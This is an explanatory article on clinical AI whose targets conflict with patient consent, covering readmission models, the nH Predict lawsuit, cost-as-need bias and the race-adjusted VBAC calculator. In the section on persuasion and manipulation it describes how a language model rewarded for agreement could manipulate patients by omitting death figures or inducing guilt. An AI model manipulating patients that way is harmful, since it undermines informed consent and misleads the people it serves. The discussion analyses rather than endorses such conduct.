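# Clinical AI whose objectives conflict with patient autonomy and consent

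## What clinical AI optimizes and what consent requires

Clinical AI is software that uses patients' data to predict what will happen to them, recommend treatment or carry out parts of their care. Hospitals, insurers and technology companies build or buy these systems to improve a chosen measure, the system's target, such as the number of deaths, length of stay or how reliably patients take their medicines. Medical ethics and law start from the principle that a capable adult decides which medical interventions to accept. Improving the target is usually compatible with the patient's decision, since most patients also want to live longer and stay out of hospital. The two conflict when the action that improves the target is one the patient does not want or has not agreed to.

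Suppose an 84-year-old woman is recovering in hospital from pneumonia. She lives alone, has heart failure, understands her condition and wants to go home with visiting carers. The hospital plans discharges with a system designed to reduce readmissions within 30 days, a common measure of hospital quality. The system recommends a nursing home.

By that measure the recommendation may be sound. Kristiansson, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the impact of discharge to nursing home on readmission and mortality*, matched 36,111 Swedish discharges to nursing homes with as many discharges to home care, all of patients over 65 with at least two diagnoses. Over 30 days the nursing-home group had a readmission rate 23% lower than the home-care group and a death rate 32% higher. For readmission or death combined, the nursing-home group's rate was 6% lower at 30 days but 5% higher at 90. Nursing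 homes may not have caused the extra deaths, because the registries hold no direct measure of frailty and the nursing-home patients may have been sicker from the start. Nursing homes may also have fewer readmissions because they care for dying residents on site when home carers would call an ambulance. The estimate for deaths varied with the method of analysis, while the one for readmissions stayed fairly steady. A system with readmission as its only target would probably learn that nursing homes reduce it, without taking the deaths into account.

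A better target would still leave out what the woman wants. Most older adults wish to stay in their own homes, and professionals who plan discharges tend to put their own judgment of safety ahead of the patient's preference, according to *Shifting the narrative from living at risk to living with risk*, a study of a decision-support tool for clinicians. Software that recommends the nursing home reinforces the judgment that already tends to prevail. In the United States, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020), which runs the main public insurance programmes, requires a discharge plan to be consistent with the patient's goals and preferences and to reduce the factors that lead to preventable readmissions, but does not rank these requirements.

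### Where the target enters

Clinical AI comes in three main kinds: risk scores, learned treatment policies and language models.

A risk score estimates the chance of an event, such as the probability p(x) that a patient with record x is readmitted within 30 days. Developers fit the model to past records labeled "readmitted" or "not readmitted", and the label determines what the model predicts. Often the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. The hospital then picks a threshold t and acts on every patient for whom p(x) ≥ t. Lowering t from 0.30 to 0.20 extends the recommendation to more people without changing the model. Users easily overlook that a 30% chance of readmission from home doesn't show how much a nursing home would lower that chance.

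A learned treatment policy chooses the action itself. Developers usually train one by reinforcement learning. The policy π maps a patient's state s to an action, and training searches for the π that maximizes the expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might choose drug doses and breathing support every few hours and receive a reward of +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise. If s contains only vital signs and laboratory results, two patients with the same values get the same recommendation, even if one wants every treatment and the other has refused a ventilator. Adding the refusal to s would not by itself make the policy honour it, because the reward depends only on survival.

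Language models generate text in reply to instructions. They can advise clinicians or talk to patients, and with access to a hospital's software they can also book a nursing-home bed, draft a referral or message a patient's daughter. In training, developers reward the answers that graders prefer, which gives the model one objective. The operator, meaning the hospital, insurer or company that deploys the model and sets its instructions, can add another with a line of text. An instruction to "encourage placement for high-risk patients" changes every later conversation without retraining, and the patient does not see it.

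Managers can also introduce a target when they use software that has none. If a hospital judges its discharge planners on readmission rates, the planners have a reason to use an accurate score to identify patients to steer away from home. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, gives the example of scheduling software that maximizes throughput, the number of patients a hospital handles. Such software may favour short visits and automatic discharge, which puts pressure on clinicians to cut the counselling time in which patients take part in decisions, and an audit of the model's accuracy would not detect this problem.

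### Consent and refusal

The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose account of autonomy is the standard one, define it as acting freely on a plan one has chosen for oneself. Informed consent, which applies this idea to medicine, is a capable patient's voluntary agreement after hearing the material facts, including the alternatives. Informed refusal is a decision to decline, made under the same conditions.

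The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the consent requirement as a veto that lets one non-expert block an intervention many experts recommend, even after agreeing to it earlier. In common law, the veto holds even when refusal could lead to serious harm or death, as *Should older people ever be discharged from hospital at night?* explains, citing a 2009 Australian judgment. However, the veto does not entitle patients to resources. Patients on a waiting list may turn down an organ but may not demand the next one, and the 84-year-old woman can refuse the nursing home without gaining a right to round-the-clock nurses in her flat.

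Valid consent has four elements: capacity, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. A patient may have capacity for one decision but not another, or lose it during a fever at night and regain it by morning. *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) notes that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults have capacity. A patient's choice therefore does not prove incapacity just because a score rates it as risky. When a patient does lack capacity, another person, called a surrogate, decides for them. Hospitals do not always document the patient's consent or the surrogate's decision. In an audit cited in *Hospital outcomes of older people with cognitive impairment*, the records of more than 30% of patients contained no consent to a change of residence.

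The law has used three standards for disclosure: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what the particular patient would find pertinent. US, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the professional standard. A reasonable patient choosing between home and a nursing home would want to hear about the Swedish death figures and the doubts about them, and a particular patient may also want to know whether she can bring her cat.

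Understanding is harder to secure, and philosophers disagree about how much of it consent needs. Some hold that a patient who has not grasped the main risks has not authorized anything. Others think a fair and real opportunity to understand is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as intuitive that a clinician who notices a misunderstanding should at least try again. A form or chatbot that only records a click gives nobody the chance to notice. Beauchamp and Childress's breakdown of consent, reproduced in the reference article *Informed Consent*, lists the recommendation of a plan as a separate element, which the patient has to understand as well as the facts. A patient who takes software's "nursing home recommended" to mean "best for you", when it means "fewest readmissions", has misunderstood the recommendation.

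If consent existed only to protect patients' welfare, the case for requiring it would weaken whenever a reliable algorithm predicted that a patient who refuses treatment now would later be glad to have had it, a possibility the encyclopedia entry raises. The usual answer is that consent also protects autonomy. A capable Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood because the decision is theirs, whatever the effect on their health. But autonomy does not explain every case either. Suppose a man refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct it. His refusal is uninformed and so not fully autonomous, yet current practice still forbids doctors to restrain him and operate. Philosophers have therefore proposed other grounds for requiring consent, including public trust, the special standing of the body, and freedom from arbitrary control by people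 who know more. Each of these grounds has counterexamples, but most do not weaken as predictions improve, so greater accuracy does not give a system authority to override a refusal.

Consent should be more demanding for some interventions than for others. For a routine blood test, a patient need do little more than hold out an arm. The standard should rise with the intervention's risk, its effect on the course of a life, how much the decision depends on contested values, how private the part of the body is, and how strong the practitioner's conflicts of interest are. Leaving home permanently rates high on several of these, and the hospital's interest in keeping its readmission rate low adds a conflict of interest.

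### Persuasion, pressure, manipulation and coercion

Consent is voluntary only if the influence behind it was acceptable. Persuasion gives a patient reasons she can assess, such as how many people in her condition are readmitted to hospital or die in each care setting. Pressure, such as a fourth visit from the discharge planner or a red flag on her chart, makes a refusal harder to sustain without adding a reason. Predictions can create pressure that nobody intends. De Melo-Martín (2026) argues in *When Medical AI Works Well* that once a risk is visible, patients may feel irresponsible if they decline monitoring, and clinicians may feel negligent if they order no further tests. A calculator that gives a woman a low chance of vaginal birth after a caesarean can put the same kind of pressure on her.

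Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misleads a person's judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics for someone who has run out of reasons but will not use force, such as exaggerating the advantages of one option or making the other person feel guilty for preferring the alternative. In a discharge conversation, that could mean giving the readmission figures but leaving out the deaths, or dwelling on how worried the patient's daughter will be. A language model can do this without any intent to manipulate if its training or instructions reward getting the patient to agree.

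Nudges are a borderline case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing incentives much. A discharge form with "nursing home" already ticked is an example. Their main defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is that every arrangement of options favours something, so somebody has to choose a default. This is a fair point about defaults in general, but Sunstein and Thaler defend nudges towards ends the person already holds, and a ticked box that serves the hospital's readmission rate does not meet that condition.

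Coercion gets compliance by force or threat, including the threat of losing care or coverage. Most philosophers define a threat against a baseline, as a proposal to leave the person seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she consents. "Your insurance will not pay for nurses at home" can be plain information if it is true and the speaker has no say in the decision. It is a threat if the speaker would respond to her refusal by withdrawing care she is entitled to. An insurer's chatbot is badly placed to deliver this message neutrally because the insurer decides whether to pay. Even when nobody voices a threat, medical ethics has generally treated consent as invalid if a patient has well-founded fears that her care will suffer if she declines. A lack of good options does not by itself rule out consent, and a very sick person with no decent alternative to an unpleasant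 life-saving drug can still consent to it.

### Paternalism and the four principles

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, lacks their consent, and is done only because the person acting believes it will benefit them. Soft paternalism permits this when the person's capacity or information is impaired. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows its condition. A hard paternalist would stop him even if he knew. On the ward, a soft paternalist could delay the discharge to check that the infection has not left the woman confused and that she realizes no carer comes at night. Once she has understood and chosen, that justification no longer applies, and sending her to the nursing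 home anyway would be hard paternalism.

Software can bring back hard paternalism without anyone deciding to. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) calls this "machine paternalism" and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by length of life without considering quality of life. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall has argued that such rankings should follow the individual patient's values. Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship*, thought it unclear how an algorithm could account for different people's preferences, though a language model can now at least ask about them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* considers McDougall's design unnecessary as long as doctors know what the system maximizes and talk with patients about what matters to them. That is a lot to expect of doctors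 because, as de Melo-Martín observes, they have to justify departing from an approved recommendation but not following it, and departing looks reckless if the patient does badly.

The third condition for paternalism, that the motive is to benefit the person, matters more for software than it first appears. Hofmann remarks that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no intentional agent behind it, and asks how anyone would know whose best interest it serves. If the hospital prefers the nursing home because readmissions cost it money, the preference doesn't meet this condition, and calling it paternalism wrongly implies that it is meant to benefit the patient.

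Beauchamp and Childress organized medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In Bioethics Today's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, they recall concluding that these "could not be convincingly ranked a priori". Each principle binds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. A numerical target instead fixes the weights in advance for everyone. The readmission target gives some weight to beneficence and none to autonomy, and including autonomy would only add another fixed weight. Although the principles have no general ranking, the common law already puts autonomy first when a capable adult refuses treatment.

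### Three conflicts that need different remedies

When a patient disagrees with a clinical AI's recommendation, the system may be optimizing a poor proxy for the patient's good. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes a risk score that selected people for an extra-care programme by their past medical spending, which stood in for illness. Black patients used fewer services even when insured, so the score underestimated their need, and they were less likely to get into the programme than other equally sick patients. A readmission target that ignores deaths has a similar fault. The remedy is technical and involves choosing a better label, including more outcomes, and retraining the model. One way to check for a poor proxy is to ask whether the recommendation would change if the system measured the patient's health perfectly.

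Sometimes a clinical AI's target is good, but the patient wants something else. Suppose a nursing home really would give an 84-year-old woman a longer life with fewer days in hospital. She may still prefer to stay in her flat. More data would increase the system's confidence in its recommendation without resolving the disagreement. It helps to ask her, record her answer and let her refusal stop the plan.

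The target may also serve other people. Shorter stays free beds for the next patients, and lower spending helps whoever pays. The payer's interest is part of the dispute over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Other people's claims can be legitimate, as organ waiting lists and infection control show, but a better label or a longer talk about this woman's preferences won't settle whether those claims justify narrowing her options. Someone accountable has to decide that and tell her the real reason, instead of presenting the decision as medical advice for her benefit.

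## Checking what a target rewards: readmission, length of stay and cost

A hospital can often find out that a system relies on a poor proxy, or benefits someone other than the patient, before anyone looks at its code. The first step is to write down exactly whom the target counts, over what period, and how it treats people who die. "Fewer readmissions" is too vague. "The share of heart-failure patients discharged alive who are readmitted to a hospital within 30 days" is precise enough to expose a flaw, because a patient who dies at home on day 12 without being readmitted counts as a success. The next step is to list every way the number could improve without the patient being better off, and to note who would gain from each and whose choices it would change.

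### Medicare's readmission penalties

The best-studied target of this kind, readmission within 30 days, comes from a payment rule. Under the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which Congress created in 2010, Medicare pays less to hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The programme first covered heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia, and its penalties took effect in October 2012. This gave hospitals a financial reason to predict which patients would return. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 350 published models that try to do so. A model built for this purpose can have most of the same problems as the payment rule.

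| How the readmission rate can fall | Is the patient better off? | Who gains | Whose choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse visits after discharge and catches a problem early | Yes | Patient and hospital | Nobody's, if the patient welcomes the visit |
| The emergency department sends home a patient who needs a bed | No | Hospital | The patient who wanted admission |
| The patient goes to a nursing home that treats her illness on site | Sometimes | Hospital | The patient who wanted to go home |
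| A doctor puts off an admission from day 29 to day 31 | No | Hospital | The patient, who waits without knowing why |
| The patient dies before returning | No | Hospital | Nobody's |

Researchers have long disagreed about whether deaths rose under the programme. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality* covered 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure, on average 80 years old, in a clinical registry of 416 hospitals. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once the penalties applied. The 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. This amounts to 16 fewer readmissions and 14 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Over a full year, there were 9 fewer readmissions and 50 more deaths per 1,000. The two one-year death rates alone suggest a 16% increase,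 but the study's hazard ratio, which compares the risk of dying throughout the year, shows a 10% increase.

Simply adding deaths to the target would not have revealed the problem. The sum of the two 30-day rates would have improved slightly, from 272 events per 1,000 patients to 270, because it gives a death the same weight as a readmission.

The registry study compares earlier patients with later ones, so anything else that changed between 2006 and 2014 could have contributed to the rise in deaths. For example, if hospitals began treating milder heart failure without admitting people, the patients they did admit would have been sicker on average, and the death rate could have risen even if the penalties harmed no one. Researchers can adjust in detail for how ill patients were, but only using what the registry records. The study describes the link as one of timing and calls for confirmation.

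Rishi Wadhera and colleagues studied whether deaths rose under Medicare's readmission penalty programme, using data on nearly 8 million discharges between 2005 and 2015. As AJMC, a managed-care journal, reported in 2018, they compared deaths in two later periods with the trend across two periods before the programme. Deaths within 30 days of discharge increased for heart failure and pneumonia but not significantly for heart attacks. For pneumonia, the rate rose by 0.26 percentage points after the programme was announced, largely among patients who died without returning to hospital. Wadhera suggested that the penalties may have pushed some doctors to avoid readmitting patients who needed hospital care, or drawn money and effort away from other improvements.

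Other analyses found no added deaths. In 2018, Rohan Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge for heart failure and pneumonia had been rising since before the programme, and that the trend did not change when it began. In 2017, Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues reported that hospitals whose readmission rates fell tended, weakly, to see their death rates fall too. Much of the disagreement is about the years before 2010. If deaths were already rising, researchers have to decide whether they began to rise faster, and the answer depends on how they estimate the earlier trend and how well they account for sicker patients.

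The evidence does not settle whether the penalties increased deaths, but readmissions and deaths moved in opposite directions for years, so a falling readmission rate does not prove that patients are doing better. These studies all examined an incentive, and none tested a model. A model trained on records from after 2012 can still inherit the problem, because those records show whom hospitals readmitted when they faced a penalty for readmissions, which may differ from who needed to be in hospital.

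A hospital's measured readmission rate can also change for reasons unrelated to its care. Medicare has calculated readmission penalties only from patients in its traditional, government-run programme, and healthier people tend to choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to provide the benefits. Where many people have switched, the patients still counted are sicker in ways the risk adjustment misses, so a hospital looks worse for the same care. According to the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*, this wrongly shifts nearly $300 million a year in penalties between hospitals, more than half the annual total. Medicare has issued a rule to include the missing data, but it will not affect penalties for several years. Until then, a hospital in such an area could buy a readmission model to fix a problem caused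 partly by how readmissions are measured.

### When a predicted stay becomes a staff goal

The hospital in the earlier example wants the 84-year-old woman to go to a nursing home because she is then less likely to be readmitted, but a Medicare Advantage insurer pays for her stay and saves money when she leaves. The hospital's system and the insurer's could therefore push her into the nursing home and then out of it, each improving its own target, without either taking account of where she wants to live.

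The best-known system used by insurers is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave hospital for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, described how the system works. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long she will stay and when she will leave. NaviHealth had published no study of how accurate those estimates were.

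The tool predicts how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, told the reporters that length of stay is not a biological variable. Some people leave a nursing home because they have recovered, and others because their money or insurance has run out. A tool trained on both groups treats a stay that ended too early as a normal recovery.

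Shorter stays can be good for patients. Nursing homes have a history of keeping patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid them to, most people would rather be at home, and leaving sooner lowers the risk of infection. Former naviHealth staff told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand what patients were likely to need. They objected to how managers used it after the 2020 purchase, when the predicted discharge date became a target.

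According to internal documents that the reporters obtained, case managers had a goal of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within less than 1% in 2023. The goal applied to the total, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 in 2023. Suppose the predictions were right on average and actual stays varied around them by about five days, a modest spread for people recovering from strokes and broken hips. The total for ten patients would typically vary by about 16 days. A case manager who let each patient stay exactly as long as necessary would exceed 101 days nearly half the time, so meeting the goal reliably would require discharging some patients early.

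A company spokesperson gave a different account, saying that the 1% figure used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Over many thousands of patients, a 1% margin can be a reasonable check that predictions are right on average. But former case managers said that supervisors held them to it personally, and one, Amber Lynch, said she lost her job partly for missing it. Whether staff were held to the margin personally matters more here than the quality of the model, because even an excellent forecast would put pressure on patients if staff had to make it come true.

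Individual cases are consistent with that pressure but cannot prove it. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. The tool predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff still had to move her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months and received a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge later ruled the insurer should pay in full. She was formally free to stay or leave, but her family had to decide because payment had ended, not because she had recovered. Her daughter kept her there in the hope of winning the appeal.

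### The lawsuit and what remains disputed

In November 2023 the families of two dead policyholders filed a proposed class action against UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the policyholders, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, as reported by the trade publication Healthcare Dive, the insurer ended his cover after two and a half weeks against his doctors' advice, and his family paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. The *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) states the central allegation that the tool's recommendations dictate decisions the company had promised its doctors would make individually, and that managers discipline or dismiss staff who depart from the recommendations.

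UnitedHealth denies this. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company told the court that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but that only its physicians, about 122, may refuse it. It said these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The memorandum does acknowledge that coordinators consult the tool when they choose the dates on which to review whether a stay is still necessary, although they make the final choice. A tool can influence how often people lose cover through the choice of review dates alone, because payment may end at each review.

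A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, issued by a magistrate judge, required the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, and what its internal AI review board did. It could withhold the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines the tool is based on. The magistrate judge wrote that whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions was a question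 for later in the case.

The court extended the deadline for these documents, most recently in May, in the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The plaintiffs had objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company was adding a new defence more than a year after the deadline. The allegations about the tool were still untested at that point.

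The plaintiffs' strongest public statistic comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). As their motion cites it, UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise followed the introduction of nH Predict on 1 July 2019, but naviHealth began managing this care for the insurer the same day, with its own reviewers and procedures. The figures cannot separate the software's effect from the company's. In July 2026, two senators from the same subcommittee pressed UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for records after new inspector general reports on how insurers refuse such care. Those reports also concern the insurers' practices more than any one model.

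### Why a 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed and that about 0.2% of patients appeal. Healthcare Dive also gives the 0.2% figure, citing an analysis of 2021 denials by the health research group KFF, but that analysis covered plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. If both figures are taken at face value, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 denials would not be re-examined. The error rate would be 0.18% if all of those 9,980 were correct and 99.98% if all were wrong.

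The 20 who appeal are more likely than the rest to have strong cases, determined relatives or free legal help, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some patients who receive the worst decisions may be too ill to appeal, or may die before they can. A reviewer may also reverse a denial because the nursing home has since sent better records, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

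Broader figures support a firmer conclusion about insurers, though not about the tool. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 307,000 refusals, nearly one in ten of the total, were therefore overturned on appeal. Measuring a particular tool's error rate would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of all the denials it influenced, including those nobody appealed.

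### Cost as a stand-in for need

There is little evidence about how nH Predict's model works, and the evidence about the incentive is disputed. The risk score described earlier, which used medical spending as a stand-in for illness, is a much clearer case of a fault in an AI system. Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in 2019 at a large US hospital system, which used the score to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The score predicted future costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking it against its own target would not have revealed the fault. But Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

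The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those flagged for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Retraining the model to predict a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the bias the researchers had measured. The original score harmed the autonomy of patients it wrongly ranked too low, because they were never offered help that they could accept or decline.

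Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI pitfalls and what not to do* that the developers had tried to prevent bias by leaving race out of the model's inputs. This did not help, because the bias was in the label. Adding more inputs may not help either. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when an extra input makes a model worse. Let Y be the outcome people care about, such as need for care, and Y′ the proxy the model learns to predict, such as cost. Suppose developers add an input Z to a model that already uses inputs X. If, among people with the same X, higher Z goes with higher Y but lower Y′, or the reverse, then including Z generally improves predictions of the proxy and worsens predictions of the real outcome. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the model's prediction is linear in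 Z.

Including distance from a clinic could make a model better at predicting cost but worse at identifying need. People who live far away may spend less on care because they go less often, and be somewhat sicker for the same reason. If so, a cost model that includes distance will correctly predict lower spending for them but wrongly rank them as needing less help. A developer who checks only how well the model predicts cost will keep distance as an input because it improves accuracy. To decide whether to drop it, the developer needs to know how distance relates to need, which can't be learned from the cost data.

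### Accurate predictions, harmful uses

A model can also predict the right thing and still do harm through the rule for acting on its predictions. Gichoya and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that estimated length of stay so that case managers, who help arrange discharge, could concentrate on patients likely to leave soon. Helping those patients would free beds quickly. The model associated poorer postcodes with longer stays, so the hospital would have steered help away from patients who lived there. The project was dropped before the model went into use.

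The predictions may well have been right. People with less money often have nobody at home to look after them, or a home that is hard to enter with a walking frame, so they take longer to discharge. The hospital could have used the same forecast to send case managers to them first. Applying the check would have shown early on that average stay can fall because staff hurry along patients who were about to leave anyway. The hospital gains, but patients who need help to get home lose the case manager who would have arranged it.

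What an error in a readmission model means for patients depends on how the prediction is used. Wang and colleagues tested three widely used models on 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida from 2016 to 2019. At best, a model ranked a patient who returned above one who did not about 74% of the time in Maryland and about 70% of the time in Florida. In both states, the models more often missed readmissions among white and higher-income patients and more often raised false alarms about Black and low-income patients. In Maryland, one of the three models, the LACE index, predicted that 18.6% of Black patients would return, but 12.8% did. It predicted that 12.9% of white patients would return, and 11.1% did.

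If a high score prompts a phone call from a nurse, false alarms give Black patients some extra help, and missed cases are the greater worry. But the same false alarms do harm if the score prompts a recommendation to enter a nursing home, because more Black patients are then pressed to give up their homes for a risk they do not have. Wang and colleagues warn that such error rates can mislead, partly because readmission also reflects who gets care. A flagged patient who was never readmitted may have stayed well, or may have needed a hospital bed and not got one.

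The study also left out patients who had discharged themselves against medical advice. This is statistically sound, since the hospital did not choose when they left. But it means that hospitals relying on the results know least about how the models perform for the people who most clearly refused their hospital's plan.

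## Checking whether a score puts pressure on patients: adherence, predicted success and psychiatric risk

Staff can also use an accurate score in ways that leave patients less free to refuse. A clinic may stop offering an option to everyone below a cut-off, so a reviewer should ask whether a patient with the lowest possible score can still get what she asks for. A clinician may present the score as a verdict, so the reviewer should check whether patients also hear how uncertain it is and what else they could choose. If a score triggers phone calls or messages, the reviewer should find out how many times a patient has to say no before they stop. In psychiatry, staff might also use a high score to help justify treatment by force, so the hospital should state in writing who may see the score and whether anyone may cite it in a decision to detain.

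### The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean

After one caesarean, a pregnant woman can usually schedule another or try for a vaginal birth. Rubashkin (2022), in *Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine*, reports that bioethicists regard both as safe and reasonable, and that counselling should therefore favour neither. The scar in the womb tears in about 0.5% of attempted vaginal births. One tear in 12 leads to neurological injury or death for the baby, which is roughly one in every 2,400 attempts. Caesareans also carry risks, which rise with each operation.

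In 2007 the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network, a research group funded by the US National Institutes of Health, published a calculator that estimates the chance that labour after a previous caesarean will end in a vaginal birth. Until then, the standard approach was to quote every patient a range of 60 to 90%, according to *Automating Racism*, a study of whether the tool's use was associated with unequal care. The calculator used a woman's age, body mass index, any earlier vaginal birth, the reason for her first caesarean, and her race and ethnicity. Rubashkin notes that in the network's data, Black and Hispanic women had half the odds of success of White women.

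Halving the odds makes a large difference in the middle of the scale. A White woman with a score of 60% has odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. A Black woman of the same age, weight and history would have odds of 0.75, which gives a score of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The gap is smaller near the top, where 90% becomes 82%. Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues put the usual difference at 5 to 15 percentage points in *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*.

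Sometimes the doctor decided which race to enter. Consumer Reports describes a 2018 appointment at which an obstetrician asked a patient named Mockler for her race. Her mother is Black and Native American and her father is white. Mockler remembers the doctor replying "So, Black" and selecting "African American". That choice halved the predicted odds of success, which could lower a score by up to 17 points.

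The points mattered because advice came to depend on whether a woman's score fell below a cut-off. The network later found that, among women with scores below 60%, 3.1% of those who tried labour had complications affecting mother or newborn, against 1.5% of those who scheduled a caesarean. The network and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists then suggested that a scheduled caesarean could be safer for women below 60% or 70%. A doctor can describe the same finding as double the risk or as 16 more cases per 1,000, and a woman alarmed by the first description might reasonably accept the risk when she hears the second. In a survey Rubashkin cites, about one in five certified nurse midwives reported that institutions used the calculator to discourage or prohibit attempts at vaginal birth.

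*Epistemic Silences and Experiential Knowledge in Decisions After a First Cesarean* reports that when the score was low, some providers abandoned shared decision-making and talked Black and Hispanic women who wanted a vaginal birth into surgery. Percentages suit this kind of persuasion because they "feel like facts", according to *Race, Risk, and the VBAC Calculator* (Blog of the APA, 2026). But in *Patient-Led Approaches to a Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery Calculator*, a study of 31 patients with scores from 12% to 95%, those set on a vaginal birth often gave the number little weight, and Black and Hispanic participants rejected the implication that their bodies were less capable. These accounts do not show how common the steering was, but they do show that a tool designed to inform a patient's choice could instead take that choice away.

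The race adjustment also produced misleading scores for many of the women it affected. Bervell and colleagues cite a review of 302 women who had tried labour. Among those who gave birth vaginally, the original calculator would have given an unfavourable score to 44.6% of the Hispanic women and 43.9% of the Black women, compared with 9.5% and 12.1% without race. *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* compared the two versions of the calculator. Under the old one, most White patients who had another caesarean had scores above 65%, while most Black and Hispanic patients who gave birth vaginally had scores between 35% and 65%.

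The label partly reflects clinicians' decisions. Labour ends in a caesarean when a clinician decides to operate, and clinicians who expect labour to fail may decide sooner. Bervell and colleagues warn that the race adjustment could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because lower scores encourage clinicians to recommend labour to fewer Black and Hispanic women. The MFMU Network's web page for the current calculator, *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, states that the calculator's data come from births between 1999 and 2002 and that the estimate should not be the only basis for a decision about care.

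In 2021 the network removed race and ethnicity from the score's inputs and added treatment for chronic high blood pressure. The change did not reduce accuracy. With either version, a woman who gave birth vaginally scored higher than one who did not about 75% of the time.

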